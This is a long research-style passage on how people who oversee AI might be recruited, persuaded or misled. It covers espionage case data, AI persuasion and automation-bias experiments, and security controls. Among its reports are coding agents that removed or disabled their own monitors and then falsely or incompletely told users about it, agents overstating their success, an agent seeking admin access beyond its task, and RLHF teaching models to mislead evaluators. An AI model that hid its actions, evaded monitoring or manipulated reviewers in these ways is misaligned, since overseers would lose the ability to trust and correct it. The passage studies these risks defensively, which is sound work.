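Money was the most common main motive in every period, but by 1990–2015 loyalty to another country or cause was almost as common. Herbig's summary gives a figure of 28% for money in the most recent group, but this is a share of all the motives recorded, and most people had several. Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people, or 55%. Yet 68% of the group received no payment, often because the authorities stopped them before they could pass anything on.

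Scientists and technical workers are common among the 209. When the 209 began spying, 60 worked in communications or intelligence, 48 in scientific or professional jobs, and 43 in general or technical jobs. Another 31 had support or administrative jobs, and 27 had other occupations or none. The scientific and professional group includes other professionals as well as scientists, so the 48 are not all technical experts.

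Sixty-two people had no security clearance when they started spying, and 21 of them relied on an accomplice who had access. Someone who wants a confidential safety evaluation might likewise approach an evaluator's partner or a former colleague instead of the evaluator.

#### Life before the offence

Herbig also recorded people's circumstances in the six months before they began spying. The most common problem was debt, which affected 68 people (33%). Twenty had marital problems, 20 had begun an affair, and 19 had separated or divorced. Seven had lost a relative or close friend. One person can appear in several groups.

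She separately looked for a final event that seemed to trigger the espionage. For 16 people it was an immediate financial crisis, for another 16 a conflict at work or with another person, for five a separation or divorce, and for two a threat to themselves or their family.

Much of the information is missing, so the true number with each problem could be higher. The figures could also exaggerate how much spies differ from their colleagues, because journalists look hard for debts and affairs after an arrest, and nobody investigates an honest colleague's finances in the same way. Herbig had no matching sample of people who held similar jobs and did not spy.

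Even if spies are more likely than their colleagues to be in debt, investigating people with debts would find few spies. Suppose 100,000 people have access to secrets, 20,000 of them have serious debts, and 12 are spies. If a third of the spies have serious debts, an employer would have to investigate 20,000 people to find four spies, and would miss the other eight. Because almost everyone in debt is not a spy, the employer has better reason to offer them help than to accuse them.

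Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) has also collected insider cases. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* draws on that collection and other sources, and sorts most cases involving computer systems into five kinds: helping outsiders break into a network, taking confidential information, illegally looking up records or corrupting a process, sabotage, and fraud. A reviewer who took a bribe to close an alert would be corrupting a process. Studies of espionage offer little evidence about this risk because they concentrate on people who pass on information.

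### Spies who knew the methods

#### Aldrich Ames

Ames worked in counterintelligence at the CIA, so his job was to protect the agency from foreign spies. In 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, hoping to avoid bankruptcy by selling some information once, for $50,000.

Victor Cherkashin, the Soviet embassy's head of counterintelligence, paid Ames and did not threaten him. According to Cherkashin's memoir, which Burkett quotes, he told Ames that the Soviets' only concern was his security. He then asked which of the CIA's sources inside the KGB, the Soviet security service, might learn about Ames and expose him. Ames wrote down the names of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union.

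Ames had volunteered, but Cherkashin still persuaded him to do far more than he had planned, presenting the betrayal as a joint effort to keep Ames safe. This account comes from Cherkashin, who claims credit for the success, so it may exaggerate his skill, but it shows how a volunteer can still be manipulated.

Ames's expertise made the request effective because he knew which sources could give him away, and naming them helped protect him. His spending later helped investigators identify him. On a salary below $70,000, he paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work. He spied for nine years, was paid an estimated $2.7 million, and received a life sentence in 1994.

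#### Ana Montes

Montes became the leading analyst on Cuba at the US Defense Intelligence Agency while spying for Cuba. She met Marta Velazquez in 1984, when both were studying at Johns Hopkins University. Herbig bases her account of the recruitment largely on a US indictment of Velazquez. According to the indictment, Velazquez was already a Cuban agent when she befriended and recruited Montes. The two travelled secretly to Cuba in 1985 for training that included coded radio messages and practice lie-detector tests.

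Montes then spied for Cuba for more than 16 years, out of conviction and without a salary. Meanwhile the US government promoted her and gave her several awards for her analysis, according to Burkett. She gained access and trust through her subject knowledge, and the Cubans had taught her to avoid detection. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, and she pleaded guilty the following year.

Better knowledge of recruitment methods would have done little to stop Montes, because she agreed with the cause. Her colleagues would also have struggled to spot a problem in her work, since she knew more about Cuba than most of its readers. A respected AI evaluator who secretly favoured a competitor or another government would have a similar advantage.

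#### Benjamin Bishop

Bishop worked on cyber defence as a contractor for US Pacific Command in Hawaii and held a top-secret clearance. In June 2011, aged 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference, and they became lovers. She asked for advice and sources for her research. Bishop took classified documents home to prepare his answers, then emailed her classified information.

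His clearance required him to report contacts with foreigners. He reported the woman but changed her name to a masculine form to hide the affair. Because he knew the rules, he knew what to conceal. His knowledge of cyber defence did not help him when the person asking was someone he knew. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to seven years and three months.

Newspapers called the relationship a "honey trap", a romance designed to extract secrets. Prosecutors did not charge or name the woman, and Herbig reports no finding that she worked for Chinese intelligence. Bishop's lawyer said his client had acted out of love. Bishop might have disclosed the same information to someone who had no plan to recruit him.

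#### John Reece Roth

Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee and an expert in plasma physics, led research on drone technology under a US Air Force contract that barred him from sharing the results with foreign nationals. Despite warnings that he was breaking the law, he let graduate students from China and Iran work on the project. He also emailed documents to professional contacts in China and took other documents there to present. In 2008 a court convicted him on all counts, and he received a four-year sentence.

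Roth is among Herbig's 209 cases, but nothing in her account suggests that anyone deceived or recruited him. He seems to have followed the habits of open science where the law did not allow it. His expertise gave him valuable information to share, but it did not make him heed the warnings. Many AI researchers also come from universities, where publishing and helping foreign colleagues are normal, so they may need to change habits they consider virtues.

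### Allegations at AI and technology companies

Foreign spies are targeting leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The newspaper drew on court records and more than 20 interviews with company staff, security specialists and former law enforcement personnel. It named China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as sources of the threat. Interviews can reveal a pattern but not how many attempts there were, and greater attention to espionage could produce more reports even if attempts were not increasing.

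AI companies are taking the danger seriously. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they are recruiting intelligence staff, and The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that OpenAI and others teach employees about honey traps. However, the public cases from late 2026 were still allegations in early December.

#### The recording device at OpenAI

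On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors said that security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it.

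Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, not with espionage or theft of trade secrets. A judge initially held him without bail as a flight risk after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported.

In November the same judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, half of it guaranteed by three friends (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). *OpenAI Bugging Case* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing CNBC, quotes a defence motion that said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume their investigation was complete. They then asked a court to return him to custody, with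 a hearing due on 3 December (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

Even if a court convicts Alfozan of planting the device, that alone would not prove that anyone recruited or manipulated him, because he could have had his own motive. The case shows that a company must consider what its engineers can physically reach, since the recorder was in a room where executives discussed confidential research and plans.

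#### Surveillance of Palantir employees

On 18 November 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, for stalking, fraud and acting as an unregistered foreign agent. The alleged targets worked at Palantir, a technology and defence company. The opinion article *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) summarises the government's claims, including that D'iu followed employees to their homes, tried to photograph their screens in coffee shops, and kept a notebook with ten addresses and an assessment of employees' strengths and weaknesses.

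If the claims are true, the notebook looks like part of the spotting and assessing stages of recruitment, although someone planning theft or blackmail could also want it. An employee's technical skill would offer little protection here, because the employee has no message to inspect or request to refuse. Durns writes that one woman was followed for nearly 30 miles, and that a police report afterwards led D'iu to change his car and phone.

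#### A disputed relationship at Nvidia

The New York Times also reported that US officials believe a woman who had a relationship with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chip company Nvidia, is a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang told House committee leaders that he did not believe she was a spy, and China's foreign ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", Prokerala reported. According to Newsweek's report on Huang's Senate testimony, *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026), a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. A relationship with a suspected agent is a reason to investigate, but it is not evidence of recruitment.

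### The people missing from the files

Foreign governments want secrets, and scientists and intelligence officers often hold them, so spies from these professions are not evidence that such people are unusually easy to recruit. Herbig makes a similar point about sex. Only 18 of the 209 people were women, but men held far more of the jobs with access to secrets.

Scientific and professional workers made up 23% of Herbig's cases. Estimating their relative risk also requires knowing their share of all people with access, which Herbig does not give. They would have been about 2.7 times as likely as others to appear in her collection if that share was 10%, but less than half as likely if it was 40%. Her data are consistent with either.

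The collection also leaves out spies who were never caught. If expertise helps spies avoid detection, known cases may understate how many experts spy. They may also exaggerate how careless expert spies are, since spending like Ames's makes spies more likely to be caught.

Detection can also depend on luck. The FBI found Kuo because his name was in an address book belonging to Chi Mak, an electrical engineer who had passed information to China for decades. It learned about Velazquez only when Montes described her after pleading guilty. Without those leads, Kuo and Velazquez might never have appeared in any study.

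The files also omit experts who refused an approach, so, like the published attacks on developers, they cannot show how often experts give in.

A study by MITRE, a US research organisation, avoids part of this problem because it started with everyone who received an approach. Researchers sent employees three messages based on ones foreign adversaries had used, each more explicit than the last. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* found that employees reported no more than 39% of these incidents. The researchers then interviewed both those who had reported the messages and those who had not.

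Many of the employees who didn't report the messages may simply have ignored them rather than agreed to spy. Ignoring the messages protected these employees but gave their colleagues no warning. An AI company could send similar messages to its evaluators and to staff in other departments to learn whether technical experts report more of them. The test would not show who would accept a real offer after months of friendship or during a financial crisis.

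## Experiments on AI persuasion and on experts who take advice from AI

An AI system may exchange messages with an engineer all day, while a spy recruiter has to arrange meetings. In experiments, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations with members of the public. Radiologists and physicians often accepted wrong advice from a machine about their own field, though the most experienced radiologists did so less often. None of these experiments tested whether AI oversight staff can be persuaded or misled, so the evidence about them is only indirect.

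### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting data so that they could not quietly change them to get a better result.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each person a human or an AI persuader, and participants were not told which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political, and the researchers measured persuasion as the change in agreement compared with that group.

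The human persuaders were a demanding test for AI. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

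| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who returned for about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The 4.1 comes from a separate analysis that compared each group only with AI in the same experiment. By that measure, AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 afterwards. The debaters themselves improved by only about one point, which was not statistically significant, so coaching may not explain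 all of the narrowing.

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the persuaders' group.

People may tell a researcher that they have changed their mind without acting any differently, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's effects on attitudes and on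 behaviour can be uncorrelated. A system that is better than another at changing a reviewer's opinion might therefore be no better at getting the reviewer to approve something.

Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. With a reviewer, though, an effect that lasts a few minutes could be enough, because the agent can act as soon as it has approval.

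### Why AI was more persuasive

AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to send messages of about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

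The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation between group averages, and the restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiments do not prove that the number of claims caused the differences in persuasiveness.

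The claims did not need to be true to persuade listeners. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). In a 14-minute conversation with 37 claims, the listener has about 23 seconds per claim, which is rarely long enough to check it.

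Reviewers of AI agents may face a similar problem, since an agent can write a long justification faster than anyone can read it. The experiments therefore give some support for limiting how much a reviewer must read before deciding. The support is indirect because the experiments tested the restriction in a live conversation, not on written requests for approval.

### Whether knowledge protected the listeners

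AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 among those who knew more. Each figure is the AI's effect minus the human persuaders' effect, so the smaller lead among listeners who knew more doesn't by itself show that knowledge protects people from AI persuasion.

AI's lead over human persuaders cannot by itself show how susceptible more or less knowledgeable people were. Suppose AI moves both groups by 14 points, while human persuaders move less knowledgeable people by 7 points and more knowledgeable people by 8.6. AI's lead would then be 7 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 among more knowledgeable people, even though knowledge gave no protection against AI. The true effects could be different from those in this example.

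The elite debaters were only persuaders, never targets, so the experiments show that AI argued better than they did but don't test whether it could change their minds. People who argue well may spot weak arguments quickly, or they may be good at finding reasons for whatever they already want to believe.

The listeners were members of the public discussing politics, where values matter and many questions have no agreed answer. An evaluator can often check whether a claim is true by running a test or reading a log, which should help if there is time. The listeners also had no history with their persuaders, whereas staff may have worked with the same AI system for months. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could sway the people who audit it, but did not test this. Dassanayake and colleagues have called on AI companies to assess explicitly whether their models could manipulate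 the companies' own staff.

### Experts who receive wrong advice from a machine

Medicine has better evidence on whether expertise protects the recipient of a message, because several experiments have given doctors wrong advice in their own field. These experiments measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation.

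Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each X-ray came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
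|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced ones classified fewer than half of those X-rays correctly. A manager who saw only the results with correct suggestions would have had no reason to think one group was safer than another.

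The experiment probably overstates the harm of bad advice, because the radiologists never classified the X-rays without a suggestion, and correct suggestions may have raised their scores above their normal level. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a medical product, although a lower rate might make radiologists less watchful.

A newer experiment included that missing comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that researchers led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham had ten people read breast X-rays without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The final test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark. The typical reader found 71% of those cancers alone and 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less closely at these images when using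 the tool.

The tool's false alarms did not cause similar harm. When the tool marked something that was harmless, the typical reader correctly cleared 39% of cases with its help and 21% without it. Everyone read the images without help first, so practice or chance could explain part of either change. But the results suggest that experts can reject a specific claim more easily than they can notice an omission, because a mark gives them something to examine and a missing mark gives them no reason to look again.

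A small study of brain scans fits this pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. When AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune, even to false alarms.

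The same problem could affect oversight staff who rely on a monitor to pick out suspicious agent sessions. An experienced reviewer might easily dismiss a false alarm but look less carefully at a session in which the monitor flagged nothing.

#### Physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group's recommendations were free of errors, while the researchers inserted errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

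Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

These averages cover all six cases, including three on which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about twice the difference between the averages. The physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

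The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to bad advice. It had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Machine-learning researchers know far more about how language models fail than a 20-hour course can teach, and the trial did not test whether that knowledge would protect them from bad advice.

#### When experts distrust the machine

Experts sometimes defer less to AI than to people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, published in January 2026, a second reader checked a first opinion on each breast X-ray, which came from either AI or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from AI. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that AI had correctly identified. Overall accuracy was lower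 when the first reader was AI rather than a person (80.8% compared with 85.0%), partly because AI raised more false alarms at the setting the researchers chose.

The second readers had to check someone else's opinion, whereas the radiologists in the other experiments had a tool that was supposed to help them. This may have made the second readers more critical, although the studies differed in too many other ways to prove it. Reviewers of AI agents are also supposed to check the agents' work, but many use AI tools for the rest of their job, and the habit of trusting those tools may carry over to their reviews.

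### How a mistake differs from manipulation

In two of these experiments, researchers planted the errors, and in the others the software made mistakes on its own. None of the AI systems aimed to mislead doctors, but the results are still relevant to manipulation because a misleading answer works only if the expert accepts it without checking. These experiments show how often experts do that even when nobody has designed the answer to convince them.

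Manipulation could be more dangerous than error because a manipulator can choose when to mislead. A system that is accidentally wrong once in 1,000 requests will usually be wrong about something minor, but a manipulative system could be accurate 999 times and mislead the reviewer about the one request that matters. Its good record would make the reviewer more trusting, just as the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment helped make the supposed system credible.

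Oversight staff could be harder to mislead than the doctors were, because the radiologists and physicians had little reason to suspect that the advice might be deliberately wrong, whereas a safety evaluator's job is to consider that possibility. Accuracy on planted errors is therefore a useful measure of how carefully reviewers check advice, but it cannot measure how often a manipulative system would succeed.

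### Answers that please evaluators

AI companies often train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training rewards the first model for answers with high predicted ratings. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

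Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made wrong answers more convincing. For the programming part, they recruited ten computer science or electronic engineering students experienced in Python. Each had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it and write tests for it.

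The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before the feedback training and 47.9% after it, although the model had barely improved at the task. They also spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the change. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. Among 35 evaluators who answered questions about long texts, the share of wrong answers accepted rose by about 24 percentage points.

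The experiment used small models that are far out of date, and later work has cast doubt on the explanation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in real products.

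The reported bugs affected how the models learned, so they do not change the fact that experienced programmers accepted nearly half of the wrong programs. But the 2024 experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary feedback training causes such a large effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence that feedback training can make answers more popular and more misleading. After training, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). The study counted misleading language but did not show how many experts that language would fool.

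### False reports from coding agents

Technical staff already receive false reports from AI systems at work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. At that rate, an engineer handling 50 sessions a day would receive about one such report daily.

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its coding agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. In one case, according to Zorz (2026) in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, an agent removed a monitor during routine work and told the user the job was done without mentioning the removal. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor", in OpenAI's words, quoted in ABC News'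 *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Suspicion and technical knowledge had already led the user to ask the right question, but the agent answered it falsely. Asking the same agent another question might have produced another false answer. Reading the code could have shown whether the monitor was still there.

In the other case, an agent told not to post messages in the company's chat system also switched off safety alerts. Zorz writes that the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. A true but incomplete answer like this can be harder to challenge than a false denial, because checking it would confirm it.

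The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The cases therefore do not prove that either agent set out to manipulate anyone. They also give little evidence of how often staff believe such answers, since neither Zorz nor ABC News reports whether the user accepted the denial.

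### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

An AI system can also affect what a technical expert believes about the system itself. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, began testing its chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful language in 2021 and came to believe that it was sentient. In June 2022 he told the Washington Post this and published an edited transcript of conversations with the chatbot. Google said that its specialists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

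Lemoine did not think LaMDA had fooled him. He said he had reached his conclusion about its sentience as a priest rather than as a scientist, based on his religious beliefs. In his view, no scientific framework existed for settling the question, and Google had refused to let anyone build one. He understood how language models worked, but he considered the question religious, so that knowledge could not settle it.

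Most AI researchers who commented thought Lemoine was wrong to believe that LaMDA was sentient, but a mistaken belief is not proof of manipulation. Nobody has shown that LaMDA was pursuing any aim. One of Lemoine's questions in the transcript assumed that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and a chatbot trained to give plausible replies would tend to go along with that. Google still lost control of confidential material because Lemoine, who had authorised access, had come to feel responsible for the system he was testing.

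## Controls that work even when someone is deceived

Training rarely stops people from being fooled, but an organisation can still limit the damage when they are. The evidence is strongest for login keys, which have blocked attackers who already had the right passwords. Requiring two people to approve an action protects much less than it appears to if both rely on the same information. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary companies and hospitals, so applying it to AI oversight takes some judgement.

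| Control | Manipulation it can stop | Main evidence | Tested on AI oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Deception that captures login details | Real attacks on companies | No, but the logins are the same |
| Limited access | Any kind, by capping the damage | Expert judgement | No |
| Second-channel check | Impersonation and false claims | Individual cases | Only in a small test of an automated checker |
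| Delay | Pressure to act at once | Individual cases | No |
| Easy reporting | Any approach that someone notices | Phishing trials | No |
| Two-person approval | Manipulation of one approver | Hospital studies | No |
| Automated check of agents' actions | Misleading requests from agents | Tests on coding agents | Yes |

### Security keys

A security key is a small device that proves a user's identity to a website. It ties each login to the web address where the user registered the key, so a login on a fake site is useless to the attacker even if the user doesn't notice that the site is fake.

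In July 2022, attackers sent similar text messages to employees of two technology companies. At Cloudflare, which runs internet security services, at least 76 people received one in less than a minute. The message linked to a copy of the company's login page, where three employees entered their usernames and passwords. The attackers tried to log in with these but failed because Cloudflare also required a physical security key. Cloudflare (2022) found no sign that they had got into any system.

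Twilio, which sells text messaging and phone services to other businesses, fared worse. Its *Incident Report* (2022) describes hundreds of messages to current and former employees. Some recipients entered their details, which the attackers used to reach internal tools and the data of 209 customers. The attackers also added their own devices to the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's authentication app. Twilio noticed the intrusion on 4 August, last saw unauthorised activity on 9 August, and then gave security keys to all its employees.

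Twilio and Cloudflare may have differed in other ways that affected the outcome. Twilio does not state how many employees entered their details or what second login step they had been using. It may also have faced a more persistent attack. Okta, whose login pages the attackers copied, reports in *Detecting Scatter Swine* that the attackers often targeted the same organisation with several fake sites within hours. Cloudflare had seen only one wave when it published its account, and it had blocked the fake site on company devices within about three minutes of the first messages. Cloudflare also sells some of the products it credits with protecting it.

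Cloudflare's login records are better evidence than the comparison with Twilio. They show attempts in which the password was correct but the key check failed, so the key blocked the logins after employees had been deceived. Only three employees were involved, but this evidence doesn't depend on Twilio being a fair comparison.

Cloudflare's *The (hard) key to stop phishing* (2022) reports that the company had allowed only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021 and, like Google, had seen no successful phishing attack since introducing hardware keys. This is encouraging because attackers have good reason to target both companies, but neither ran a trial, and any successful attack that went undetected would not be counted. Cloudflare also cites Google research that found hardware keys to be among the most secure login methods.

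These results should apply well to oversight staff, because an evaluator logs in the same way as anyone else. But a security key protects only the login. It would not have helped Jason Saayman, who installed a malicious program during a video call, and it has no effect on a bribe or on a misleading request from an AI agent. The fake page sent to Cloudflare's staff was also set up to download remote-control software. No employee reached that step, and Cloudflare says other security software would have blocked it.

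Keys also work only on services that accept them, and Troy Hunt's newsletter provider didn't accept them. Login codes sent by text message can expose one company to another's mistakes. Twilio delivered some of these codes to Okta's customers, and Okta switched to another provider after learning that Twilio had been breached.

### Limited access and RAND's security levels

Limiting people's access to what their work requires is one of the few controls that help against every form of manipulation, including bribery and threats, because they can't hand over access they don't have.

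Model weights suit this approach. RAND points out that most people who work with a model do not need to read all of its weights, so a company can let them use it through an interface that makes copying the weights difficult. The weights of leading models also take up terabytes, which makes a theft easier to notice or prevent. Smaller secrets are harder to protect. RAND notes that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture (the design of its network), and the same is true of many safety test results.

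RAND's 2024 report defined five levels of security for model weights. It also identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker explains that level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against criminal groups or insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the company a priority target. The speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. Companies do not publish this information, so the estimate is one person's impression and may be out of date.

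RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 specialists, not on counts of attacks. It averaged their estimates of which attackers could carry out which attacks, though some of the specialists disagreed significantly. The levels give companies and governments a shared vocabulary, but nobody has shown that a company at level 4 suffers fewer thefts than one at level 3.

Nevo has since proposed a national programme to reach level 5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), sets out detailed requirements for that level. Their task force wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

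The draft would keep the most sensitive weights on computers in a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on how fast data can leave those computers would make the weights hard to steal even if every other measure failed, whether employees were loyal, deceived or corrupt.

It could also slow research. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. The draft does not yet include measures specific to AI systems that deliberately work against their developers, although many of its defences against spies should also help against such systems.

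Limits on access also matter for approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that staff had asked to set up read-only access to billing. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it. If the person approving such requests could not grant full control, a careless approval would have done no harm.

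### Second-channel checks and delays

A second-channel check means confirming a request by a route that the requester did not supply, such as a phone number already on file. It works against impostors, but not when someone lies under their real identity or when the requester and the recipient are colluding.

The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Alex Engler, the former White House official, exposed a false invitation by asking others in his field about it. This took little effort, but a few successes cannot show how often people would remember to check. An organisation can avoid relying on memory by requiring the check for certain requests, such as those to reset an evaluator's login or send test results outside the company.

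When an AI agent makes the request, the equivalent control is to check a record the agent cannot edit. Checking such a record could have exposed the OpenAI agent that falsely denied removing a monitor.

Anthropic uses a similar idea in the automated check for Claude Code, its coding agent. A separate model decides whether to block each risky action. It receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checker did worse on a set of real unauthorised actions when engineers also gave it the agent's messages and tool outputs.

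This is one of the few results that come directly from checking AI agents. The set contained only 52 actions, the engineers added two kinds of information at once, and the checker was a model, not a person. Still, the result gives some reason to show human reviewers an agent's planned action before its explanation.

Delays give someone time to notice a problem before the damage is permanent. A one-day wait before using new software packages would have kept the malicious version of axios out of OpenAI's signing process. In the 2022 attack on Cloudflare, the attackers registered the fake address less than 40 minutes before sending their messages. Cloudflare then decided to restrict access to sites with addresses less than 24 hours old.

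Software can enforce both of these delays without anyone needing to be suspicious. A delay before a person's decision takes effect is less certain to help, because the person may wait and then go ahead anyway. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuasive effect of AI had mostly faded after five to ten months, but that does not show how much would fade overnight.

Delays can also be dangerous in an emergency. A sensible compromise would let any reviewer stop an agent immediately, but require a wait before anyone could delete data, release a model or switch off a safeguard.

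### Reporting without punishment

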